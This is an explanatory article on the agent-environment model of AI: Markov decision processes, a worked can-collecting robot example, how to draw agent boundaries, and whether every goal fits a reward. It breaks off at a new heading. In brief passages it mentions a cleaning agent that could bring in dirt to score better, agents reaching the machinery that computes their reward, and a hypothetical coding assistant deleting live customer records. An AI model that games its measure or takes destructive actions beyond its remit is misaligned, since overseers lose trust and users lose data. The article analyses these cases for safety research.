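# The agent-environment model of AI and its reliance on objective functions

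## What is the agent-environment model, and where did it come from?

The agent-environment model is the usual way artificial intelligence (AI) researchers describe an intelligent system. It divides the world into an agent, which selects actions, and an environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. The agent receives information from the environment and acts on it in return. An objective function, a rule that assigns a number to outcomes or behaviour, measures how well the agent does. Chess programs, thermostats, warehouse robots and the software that picks which advertisement to show all fit this description.

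Much of AI theory starts from the agent-environment model, as does much of the work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Given a system's possible actions and its objective, a researcher can work out in theory which behaviour would score best and ask whether anyone would want it. How well this reasoning applies to real machines depends on what the model leaves out.

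### The parts of the model

The most widely used version comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set it out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the field. At each time step, the agent receives the *state* of the environment, a description of the present situation, and selects an *action*. One step later it receives a *reward*, which is always a single number, along with the next state, and the loop repeats. For a chess program, the state is the position, the action is a move, and the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any move before the end. For a controller running a vat of bacteria that make a useful chemical, the state is a list of sensor readings, the action is a target temperature and stirring rate, and the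 reward is the rate at which the bacteria produce the chemical.

An *observation* is what the agent receives, which may be less than the full state. A card player sees only one hand, for example, while the state of the game includes everyone's. A *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent has observed to what it does. A thermostat's policy is to switch the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it. In general, a policy gives a probability for each available action. The *return* is the total reward from some moment onwards. If a robot receives −1 for each step in a maze and takes twelve steps to get out, its return is −12. In reinforcement learning, the objective function is the expected return. Elsewhere it takes other forms, such as journey time, which a route planner minimizes. Sutton and Barto proposed the reward hypothesis, the contested claim that every goal can be expressed as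 maximizing expected return.

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. That usually includes a robot's own motors, so "agent" in this sense rarely means the whole robot.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, makes the mathematics manageable by assuming that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action, not on anything earlier. The function p(s′, r | s, a) then describes the environment completely. It gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r when the agent takes action a in state s. Sutton and Barto treat this assumption as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state must contain whatever in the past still matters. In chess, the arrangement of the pieces is almost enough, but the right to castle and the rule on repeated positions depend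 on earlier moves, so the state must also include the relevant information about those moves.

Some tasks never end, and there a plain sum of rewards can grow without limit. The standard remedy is to discount later rewards:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from time t, and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum is finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts.

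### A robot that collects cans

Sutton and Barto's example is small enough to solve by hand. A robot collects empty drink cans in an office, and its battery is either high or low. In both states it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one. When the battery is low, it can also return to its base and recharge. A search that starts on a high battery leaves it high with probability α and otherwise runs it down to low. A search that starts on a low battery leaves it low with probability β and otherwise drains it completely. Someone then has to rescue the robot, which receives a reward of −3, and the battery goes back to high. Waiting uses no charge, and the robot collects no cans while it recharges.

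The textbook leaves most of the quantities as letters. Suppose a search brings in 2 cans on average and a wait brings in 1, with α = 0.8, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.9. Let V(high) and V(low) be the expected return from each state under the best possible policy. The Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, sets the value of a state equal to the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, for whichever available action makes that total largest. Applying it to both states gives two equations, with one line inside the brackets for each action.

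V(high) = the larger of
- search: 2 + 0.9 [0.8 V(high) + 0.2 V(low)]
- wait: 1 + 0.9 V(high)

V(low) = the largest of
- search: −1 + 0.9 [0.6 V(high) + 0.4 V(low)]
- wait: 1 + 0.9 V(low)
- recharge: 0.9 V(high)

The −1 in the third line is the average result of searching on a low battery, with a 0.4 chance of 2 cans and a 0.6 chance of −3.

The easiest way to solve these equations is to guess a policy and check it. One guess is that the robot should search on high and recharge on low. Then V(low) is 0.9 V(high), and substituting that into the first line gives V(high) = 2 + 0.882 V(high). So V(high) is 2/0.118, or about 16.95, and V(low) is about 15.25. The guess is right if no other action gives a higher value.

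| Battery | Action | Expected reward now | Discounted value of what follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | 2 | 14.95 | **16.95** |
| High | Wait | 1 | 15.25 | 16.25 |
| Low | Recharge | 0 | 15.25 | **15.25** |
| Low | Wait | 1 | 13.73 | 14.73 |
| Low | Search | −1 | 14.64 | 13.64 |

None does, and since the two equations have exactly one solution, this solves the problem. When the battery is low, the best action earns nothing in the short run, yet it is better than waiting, which earns a can immediately.

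The best policy depends on numbers the designer picked. If γ is less than 5/9, the best policy on a low battery is to wait, so the robot stands in the corridor forever, taking whatever people bring it. If γ stays at 0.9 but the penalty for a rescue falls from 3 to below about 0.32, the best policy is to keep searching until the battery dies and let the staff carry the robot home.

### Hidden states and whole histories

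Real sensors seldom reveal the full state. Suppose the robot's battery gauge is wrong one time in ten. Its reading is then only evidence about the state, and the problem becomes a partially observable MDP. The usual approach is to replace the state with a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state and is updated by Bayes' rule after every observation. After the robot searches on a full battery, the probability that its charge is low is 0.2. If the gauge then reads low, the probability rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. The belief state has the Markov property, unlike single readings, so the theory of MDPs still applies, though the amount of computation required quickly becomes large.

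A more general definition drops the state. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) starts from an interface, which consists of a set A of at least two actions and a set O of observations. A history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and H is the set of all possible histories. An agent is a function λ: H → Δ(A), which takes a history and returns a probability for each action. An environment is a function e: H × A → Δ(O), which takes a history and an action and returns a probability for each observation. MDPs, with or without hidden states, are special cases. Under this definition an agent is a policy, and Abel and colleagues embrace that consequence. Two programs that work differently inside count as the same agent if they give the same action probabilities for every history.

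Marcus Hutter, a theorist of general AI, already used whole histories in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*. In the simplest case, he modelled the agent and environment as two Turing machines (idealised computers) that share two tapes, one for actions and one for perceptions. Because the complete history serves as the state, Hutter did not have to assume that the environment is Markov, that its rules stay fixed over time or that the agent can see all of it. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he claimed that every AI problem can take this form, and that the problem of maximising utility is then formally solved if the environment's probabilities are known. But in practice nobody knows those probabilities, and Hutter describes this part of the work as the essence of sequential decision theory in a new form. A complete history also never repeats, so a learner that treats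 each one as a separate situation gains nothing from experience. It needs some way to compress the past, which brings back something like a state.

Recent papers still use the history-based version. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends it to several agents, each with a policy over its own history. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a plan for systems that improve themselves, uses the same two functions and lets the reward come from either the environment or inside the agent.

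### From Aristotle to the textbook

The oldest part of the agent-environment model is the habit of taking the goal as given. Aristotle wrote in *Nicomachean Ethics* that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. They assume the end and consider how to reach it. This account leaves out chance, which Antoine Arnauld's *Logic* of 1662 added by advising readers to weigh a good or a harm by its probability as well as its size. In his lottery example, people think of winning twenty thousand crowns for a stake of one and forget that losing may be thirty thousand times as likely, which makes the ticket worth about two thirds of a crown.

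In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed multiplying the probability of each payout by its usefulness to the person, its *utility*, instead of by the amount of money. He was considering a game whose prize starts at one ducat and doubles with every coin toss until heads comes up. Its expected payout is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay a fortune to play it. Bernoulli reasoned that an extra ducat is worth less to the rich than to the poor. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave utility an axiomatic basis in their 1944 book on game theory. They showed that if a person's choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions (for instance, someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), we can assign numbers to the outcomes so that the person always picks the gamble with the highest expected number. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage extended the result to cases where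 the person isn't given the probabilities. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) calls Savage's version the de facto theory of rationality in AI and reinforcement learning.

These theorems run from consistent choices to numbers. They do not require anyone to calculate with the numbers, and that gap matters later.

Engineers arrived at a similar model through a different problem. In the 1950s, Bellman and others studied how to control a physical system so as to minimize some measure of its behavior over time, and this work produced the MDP. Control engineers call the parts of the model the controller, the plant and the control signal. Sutton and Barto chose "agent", "environment" and "action" because more readers would understand them. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Shane Legg and Hutter propose a formal measure of machine intelligence, notes that renaming the model's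 parts turns it into the control theorist's framework. The idea of trial-and-error learning came separately from animal psychology, where Edward Thorndike observed that animals tend to repeat responses that bring satisfaction. In 1948, Alan Turing sketched a machine with pleasure and pain signals. The earliest discussion of reinforcement learning in MDP terms that Sutton and Barto know of dates only from 1969.

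Economics and statistics also frame problems as optimising an objective. In economics, consumers maximise utility and firms maximise profit, while in statistics the aim is to minimise an expected loss. In the AI version, people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this the standard model and has argued that the field should replace it.

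Russell did as much as anyone to establish the agent-environment model. His textbook with Peter Norvig, first published in 1995, is built around the agent. In its second chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. They judge an agent's success by a *performance measure*, a criterion set by outside observers, because some agents could not say how well they were doing and others would fool themselves. For a vacuum-cleaning agent, the measure might be the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift, though they note in a footnote that a clever agent could then bring in dirt every morning to clean up. For every possible sequence of perceptions, an ideal rational agent takes the action that it can expect to maximise the performance measure, given the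 evidence of those perceptions and whatever knowledge its designers built in.

The word "expect" in the definition means that an agent can be rational without being omniscient. Russell and Norvig imagine someone who looks, sees no traffic, crosses a Paris street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. Crossing was still rational. Crossing without looking would have been irrational, because looking is itself an action and a rational agent would have taken it first. The definition therefore covers gathering information without a special clause.

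### What the model buys

One benefit of the model is that it describes different problems in the same terms. Russell and Norvig describe a medical diagnosis system, a program that classifies satellite images, a part-sorting robot, a refinery controller and an English tutor under four headings: percepts, actions, goals and environment. The tutor's percepts are typed words, its actions are exercises and corrections, its goal is a high student test score, and its environment is a set of students. A method invented for one such problem may therefore work on the others. For example, Bellman's equation came from outside robotics but solved the can-collecting problem above in a few lines.

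The other gain is a body of theorems. Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy, which is at least as good as every other policy from every starting state, so doing well from one state never requires doing worse from another. The optimal values are unique, and anyone who has them can act optimally by looking one step ahead, because the values already take the rest of the future into account. The table for the robot shows this one-step comparison.

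Optimality in this theory is a standard for judging approximations, because exact solutions are hard to obtain. Sutton and Barto list three requirements for an exact solution: accurate knowledge of the environment's dynamics, enough computing power, and states with the Markov property. Backgammon meets the first and third but not the second. It has about 10²⁰ states, and they estimated that solving it exactly would take the fastest computers of the time thousands of years. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program still played superbly, since it needed good moves only in positions that come up in real games. It may well have played badly in a large share of the rest.

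The theory is useful for safety because it gives the best policy for an objective before anyone builds the system. It would have shown the can robot's designers the problem with a low rescue penalty. But these results apply to an actual machine only to the extent that the machine comes close to the best policy for the objective as written.

### Being an agent and optimising something

Even very simple systems can be described as agents, so the description does not show that a system is optimising something, though people often assume it does. Russell and Norvig call the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems", and they apply it to a clock, a degenerate agent that perceives nothing and nearly always does the right thing. An agent also need not represent its goal internally. A pocket calculator's square-root function scores perfectly on its performance measure without containing any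 representation of that measure.

It is almost as easy to attribute a goal to a system as to call it an agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) observe that one can credit a broken thermostat, stuck at one output, with the goal of producing that output, and a rock with the goal of rolling downhill. Formally, if the reward is always zero, every policy is optimal, so any behaviour is consistent with maximising that reward. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system *meaningfully* has a goal depends on a further principle supplied by the observer. For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the test is whether describing the system in terms of goals helps us to understand it. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical. It still lacks a formal proof, though the zero-reward point does not need one.

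The same difficulty affects attempts to infer goals by comparing behaviour with the best possible behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) considers a mouse whose supposed goal is cheese, in a place where there is no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good and so counts as optimal. A rule against assigning goals that a system cannot affect would avoid the conclusion that a stone wants cheese. It is less clear that the rule would work for a mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it runs, where random movement looks the same as optimal movement.

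Some writers have argued from the theorems of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage that a sufficiently capable AI system will behave as an expected-utility maximiser, and will therefore pursue goals dangerously. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the first claim is empty because any behaviour would fit it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour maximises a utility function that ranks that history above all others, so even a creature that only twitches counts as a maximiser. Katja Grace replied in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that consistency still creates a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. She may be right, but that is a claim about how systems tend to change, and it needs support beyond the existence of a utility function.

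*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses a stronger sense of "optimises". It reserves the word *optimizer* for a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented within the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer in this sense, although it reliably keeps water in a bottle, but its designer was one, because they searched through possible shapes for one that would hold water. Similarly, Abel and colleagues define the reinforcement learning problem as finding the best agents among those available, and they describe this as the problem facing the agent's *designer*.

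The can robot shows why the difference matters. One version could store a two-line table that tells it to search when its battery is high and recharge when it is low. Another could store the dynamics and rewards and solve Bellman's equation each morning. As long as nothing changes, an observer can't tell them apart, and under the history-based definition they are the same agent. Suppose the office then hires a porter, and somebody cuts the rescue penalty to 0.2 in both robots' settings. The robot with the table keeps recharging when its battery is low, while the other starts searching until its battery runs flat.

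## Where does the agent end and the environment begin?

To apply the agent-environment model, someone has to decide which parts of the world make up the agent. The history-based definitions from the previous section do not settle this. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out that they are symmetric, so swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. We normally say that a thermostat controls a room by switching the heating on and off. By the same definitions, we could say that the room controls the thermostat by sending it temperatures.

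### The limit of absolute control

Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, even a robot's own motors. The robot's control software can send a motor any voltage in the permitted range, but it cannot set the arm's position arbitrarily, because the arm has weight and the motor may stall. The sensors are also part of the environment, because the software does not choose what the camera picks up. By the same reasoning, so are a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. The reward is part of the environment too, which causes problems once an agent can reach the machinery that computes it.

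The boundary marks the limit of what the agent controls, not of what it knows. For a person trying to solve a Rubik's cube, the cube is part of the environment even though nothing about it is hidden. The person may know exactly how each twist rearranges the cube and still be unable to solve it.

We can apply this rule only once we know what the agent's choices are, and Sutton and Barto use driving in an exercise to show how many candidates there are. The driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, the torques where the tyres meet the road, the muscle twitches that move the driver's limbs, or decisions about where to go. Sutton and Barto ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these.

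Suppose the car skids on wet leaves. If the actions are pedal movements, the skid is part of the environment's response to braking, and the driver can learn to brake earlier. If the actions are tyre torques, the brakes are inside the agent, and a worn brake pad violates the assumption that the agent can produce any torque it selects. If the actions are muscle twitches, the agent has to learn to move a leg before it can learn to brake on wet leaves. If the actions are destinations, the skid is only a bad result of picking that road, and experience at that level would not improve the braking.

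So the right place for the line depends on what we want the system to learn, or what we want to fix. Sutton and Barto accept this, writing that in practice the choice of states, actions and rewards determines the boundary. They add that one robot may contain several agents, and a high-level agent's decisions then form part of the state that a lower-level agent faces. In the vat of bacteria from the previous section, a target temperature is an action for the learning system and an input for the controller that runs the heater. The line may also move over time. Gupta, in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control and understanding grow. For example, a learner driver changes gear through several deliberate movements, while an experienced driver treats the gear change as one action.

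### The same learner with two guarantees

Moving the boundary between agent and environment can change which theoretical guarantees apply to a system, even if the system stays the same. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) starts with programs that learn to play video games, which commonly shrink each screen image before passing it to a neural network. We can count the shrinking as part of the environment or as part of the agent, and the program runs identically either way.

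Jiang's smallest example is a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which the learner sees a context, takes an action, receives a reward and stops. The example has two equally likely contexts, A and B, and only one action, which earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner predicts rewards by picking the best function from a fixed set, which here contains only one function. That function predicts 0.5 in both contexts, so the learner cannot tell them apart. We could therefore describe the same problem with one context, in which the reward is equally likely to be 1 or 0.

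A standard result guarantees that the learned policy earns at least

v* − 2√(C(ε + ε′))

Here v* is the expected reward of the best policy, which is 0.5 in both descriptions. C measures how well the data cover the possible actions, and equals 1 because there is only one action. The error from limited data is ε, which Jiang sets to 0. The last term, ε′, is the average squared gap between the true expected rewards and the closest function in the learner's set.

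With one context, the true expected reward is 0.5 and the function matches it exactly, so ε′ is 0 and the guarantee is 0.5. With two contexts, the true expected rewards are 1 and 0. The function is off by 0.5 in each, so ε′ is 0.25 and the guarantee falls to 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is worthless because no policy could earn less than 0. The learner earns 0.5 on average in either case.

Several other quantities also depend on the boundary, including the values of states, the optimal policy and the expected return of that policy. Suppose a player has to guess the result of a simulated coin toss. The optimal policy wins every time if the state includes the computer's random number generator, but only half the time if it doesn't. The expected return of a *fixed* policy, averaged over the usual starting conditions, doesn't depend on the boundary, because we can run the policy many times and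 average the results without deciding where the boundary is. For safety claims, this means that a measured failure rate still holds after someone redraws the boundary, but a proof that a system is close to optimal may not.

Some algorithms are unaffected by the choice of boundary. Fitted Q-iteration learns values by repeatedly fitting a function to the observed reward plus the discounted value it predicts for the next step. It uses states only as inputs to its candidate functions, so once those functions are fixed, the algorithm behaves the same under every boundary. Jiang proves a guarantee for it that doesn't depend on the boundary either, and the corresponding guarantee for the bandit is 0.5 in both descriptions.

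Monte Carlo tree search plans by repeatedly returning to the current state and trying different continuations, so it needs a definition of that state. If a programmer copies the simulator's whole memory, the copy includes the random number generator, and every "random" event comes out the same way on each attempt. If the programmer instead replays the earlier observations and actions, those events can vary between attempts.

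A planner that can foresee the dice also makes a poor teacher for a learner that cannot. Jiang constructs a game where good early moves raise an ordinary player's chance of winning, but an expert who sees the hidden state can always win at the last step. The expert has no reason to make the good early moves, so its demonstrations are useless to the learner.

### Is agency relative to a frame?

Jiang's result concerns calculations about an agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues go further and argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on choices made by whoever describes it. They start from an account of agency with four conditions: the system must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. A *reference frame* is the set of commitments we need to judge whether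 a system meets all four.

They discuss individuality using Jiang's boundaries and the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may count as part of what the person uses to act and observe, or as another object in the room.

A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its own movement, while a wall that collapses when a wrecking ball hits it does not. To make this distinction precise, Abel and colleagues turn to *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which identifies agents from a causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which. The result depends on which variables the diagram includes. If it omits the variable that a system is really trying to influence, the method labels the causes of that variable as the goal instead.

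Goal-directedness raises the problem from the previous section, that a reward that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour. We can rule out such goals, for example by preferring simple explanations, but that preference is another commitment. Adaptation is also ambiguous. A driving program that always stops at red and goes at green adapts in the sense that its output changes with its input, but not in the sense that its rule changes.

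Abel and colleagues call these commitments arbitrary, which is probably too strong. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Speed depends on the frame of reference, but that does not make it arbitrary. Our purpose usually settles which frame to use, such as the train for pouring coffee or the track for jumping off, and measurement then gives the speed. Agency looks similar. Once we agree that only a change of rule counts as adaptation, it is a fact that the driving program does not adapt.

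The comparison is weak in one respect, because physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another and no comparable rules exist for agency. Abel and colleagues also leave open which principles should guide the choice of frame.

Others want agency to be a property of the system itself. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) warns that if an external agent must define where a system ends, something else must define where that agent ends, and so on forever. The paper then sets the boundary aside and focuses on how a system initiates actions. This regress is a problem only if the observer that defines the boundary must itself be an agent, but a simple program can define it.

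### Judging by prediction

The idea that purposes can settle the matter goes back to *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971), which describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, we trace electrical currents through the circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the *design stance*, we follow the program and assume that it runs as written. From the *intentional stance*, we ask which move is most rational given the computer's information and its goal of winning. An opponent does best with the intentional stance, a programmer with the design stance and a repairer with the physical stance.

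For Dennett, something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict its behavior. The choice of stance is "pragmatic, and is not intrinsically right or wrong", but the person making the predictions does not decide whether they come true. The essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies this to AI safety and recommends that researchers stop arguing over whether future systems will "be agents" and instead ask how much sense it makes to treat them that way.

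Dennett allows even a thermostat to count as an agent. The philosopher Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, has a stricter standard. He thinks describing behaviour in terms of goals is useful when it shows what different actions have in common. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensations, and a purely mechanical description would miss what connects them. Mentioning goals adds little for a thermostat, which does everything through one switch.

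Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. A *device* is a system that we describe by how it responds to inputs, and an *agent* is one that we describe by the goal it pursues. They start with equal odds and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis covers all rules that choose the next move from the last move and what is in front of the triangle. Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were about 900 to one in favour of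 an agent. A clumsy route to the blue balloon, which took 66 steps instead of 36, was still attributed to an agent because the balloon was hard to reach by any simple rule.

In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The calculation strongly favoured a device when every agent had to stick to one goal. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, it strongly favoured an agent for the same path. The observer's assumptions therefore matter, but they do not fix the result by themselves, because a different path could have given the opposite result under either set of assumptions. The method also takes the boundary as given, since the object being judged must be specified in advance.

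### Finding agents by experiment

Orseau and colleagues look only at a system's behaviour. By that standard, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe could pass for an agent with the goal of stopping the water. Kenton and colleagues would test the rock by changing the pipe, because they define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects.

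Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but because the floor is icy, it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it goes left, the probability is 0.3, so it should go right. If the probability that the cheese is on the right is then changed to 0.1, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, the mouse's chances of success swap and it starts going left. The mouse changes its choice when the consequences change, which is the sign of an agent.

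A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenter ensures that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. This shows that its position was only a means of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such experiments recover the correct diagram of agents and goals.

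Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on how much of its history we include. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat behaves as before, so it is not an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, most policies trained by reinforcement learning no longer change after training, so the agent is usually the training process rather than the policy. A safety researcher who examined only the finished policy might find no agent and wrongly conclude that no goal had shaped it.

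*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) takes the opposite approach, ignoring how a machine came to exist and looking for a consistent way to interpret its internal states as beliefs about a hidden environment. Even a machine with no outputs can then have "actions", although they exist only in the interpretation.

Drawing the boundary in the wrong place can also lead to wrong conclusions about safety. Many reinforcement learning systems combine an actor, which selects actions, with a critic, which predicts the reward each action will bring. If we treat only the critic as an agent, its aim is to make accurate predictions, and we would wrongly conclude from the usual analysis of incentives that the system is not trying to influence the world or its reward. Treating the actor and critic as one agent reveals the incentive. Treating them as two agents with different aims is also accurate,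 but the usual analysis does not apply to two agents.

The method also fails to separate partners who have exactly the same objective. If a person and a robot share one, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

### Markov blankets

The main proposal for finding where an agent ends using statistics alone relies on *Markov blankets*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988. A variable's Markov blanket is a set of other variables that, once known, make everything else irrelevant to predicting it.

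*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea of a Markov blanket with a burglar alarm. The alarm detects movement, which may come from a burglar or a neighbour's cat, but a power surge can also set it off. A neighbour, Gloria, phones the owner when she hears it. The blanket of "movement" consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. If the owner knows about all four, he learns nothing more from Gloria's call about whether anything moved.

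According to Karl Friston's free energy principle, a self-organising system has to minimise a particular objective function to maintain itself, and a Markov blanket separates the system's internal states from the world outside. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) argues that every living system has such a blanket, with smaller blankets nested inside larger ones, from single cells up to whole organisms.

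Bruineberg and colleagues object that this conflates two ideas. Pearl's blankets are part of a model and identify the variables needed for an inference, whereas Friston's are supposed to be physical boundaries. Getting from one to the other takes extra philosophical premises, which the mathematics cannot supply. In the alarm example, a power surge is in the blanket of "movement", but it isn't part of the physical edge of anything that moves. *The empire strikes back* (Ramstead, 2021) criticises the distinction, while *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) proposes replacing it with a continuum.

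Researchers also disagree about how common Markov blankets are. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) questions the assumption that they arise whenever the inside and outside of a system are not directly connected. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) replies that they may be rare in small systems, but that essentially all physical systems have them. If so, having a blanket does not distinguish an agent from a rock.

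Newer methods make blankets more useful for finding objects. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) allows blankets to move, which helps with flames and organisms, whose boundaries also move. But someone still has to choose which blanket matters. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis*, which defends the free energy principle, describes these boundaries as "essentially relative and variable", which is close to what Abel and colleagues argue.

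### Three boundaries for a coding assistant

A company might use an AI system to write and run code. The system contains a language model, whose *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. A prompt gives the model its instructions, and a memory holds notes from earlier sessions. The system's tools include a command line and access to databases. A supervising program sends text to the model, carries out any tool calls in the reply and returns the results. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this program the *harness*.

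Suppose an employee asks the assistant to clear out old test data. The assistant's memory contains a note, correct last month, that the database named "staging" is disposable. The company has since moved live customer records there. The model writes a command to delete the database, the supervising program finds that command on its approved list, and the database tool runs it with full administrator rights, deleting the customer records.

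| Boundary | What is inside | What counts as an action | Who could have prevented the loss | What a safety test covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights | Producing text | The model's developer | Replies to chosen inputs |
| Product | Weights, prompt, memory, supervising program | Calling a tool | The maker of the assistant | Whole sessions with simulated tools |
| Deployment | All of these, plus tools and permissions | Changing a file or database | The company that installed it | The real permissions and backups |

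At the model boundary, the note is a false observation from the environment. The model's reply may have been reasonable given what it received, although its developer could have trained it to check before deleting anything. At the product boundary, the note is part of the agent, which acted on an outdated belief. The maker should have had the supervising program check what was in the database. At the deployment boundary, the action is the loss of the records, and the obvious mistake was giving the assistant administrator rights.

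Sutton and Barto's rule favours drawing the boundary around the model, since the model cannot force the supervising program to run a command or even save a note. But Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, requires an agent to keep track of its environment from one interaction to the next, so a model that handles each input separately, without memory, would not qualify. Both positions make sense for their own purposes, since an engineer training the model needs to know what training can change, while a customer needs to know what the product will do.

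Naming an agent in a diagram does not settle who is legally liable, either. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that "agency" means something different in computer science than in law and economics. The diagram can still show who could have prevented the loss, as the table does, and an investigation would often start there.

The boundary matters most for testing. A developer could test the model on thousands of deletion requests and learn how often it asks for confirmation, but not how much harm a mistake would do, because that depends on what the assistant can access. With read-only access, the same model could not have deleted anything. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's effect on the world depends on its capabilities within a particular environment. Tests with simulated tools cover more and might catch the outdated note,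 but they will miss the administrator rights unless the simulation copies them.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) draws the boundary even wider, treating people, AI agents and their surroundings as one system. If the company requires an employee to approve every deletion, that employee becomes one of the safeguards, and only a test that includes the employee can measure how often dangerous commands get through.

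## Can every goal be written as an objective function?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought ..." as maximising the expected value of the cumulative sum of a scalar (single-number) reward that the agent receives. If this is true, a designer who can't find a reward for some goal should keep looking. If it is false, some goals have no correct reward, and a system meant to pursue one of them will aim at something else whatever reward it is trained on. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the hypothesis as one of three assumptions that have shaped the field, alongside two about how researchers treat agents and learning.

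To test the hypothesis, we first have to decide what a goal is. If a goal is a particular policy that picks one definite action in each state, the hypothesis is true. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) give a reward of +1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do, and −1 otherwise. But a designer who can write that reward already knows the right action in every state, so the agent has nothing left to work out. A goal like "win the game" is more useful because it leaves the agent to find the moves.

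*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a goal as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the goal if every acceptable policy earns the highest possible expected return and every other policy earns less. The paper proves that in some environments, some goals cannot be expressed by any *Markov* reward, meaning one that depends only on the current step. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates this result as holding in every finite environment, which is too strong, because in an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest can express any such goal.

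Sets of acceptable policies that no reward function can express are still common. Abel and colleagues tested 200 random sets of policies per setting in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting included some sets that no reward function could express. The share that a reward function could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

### A guard robot that must vary its route

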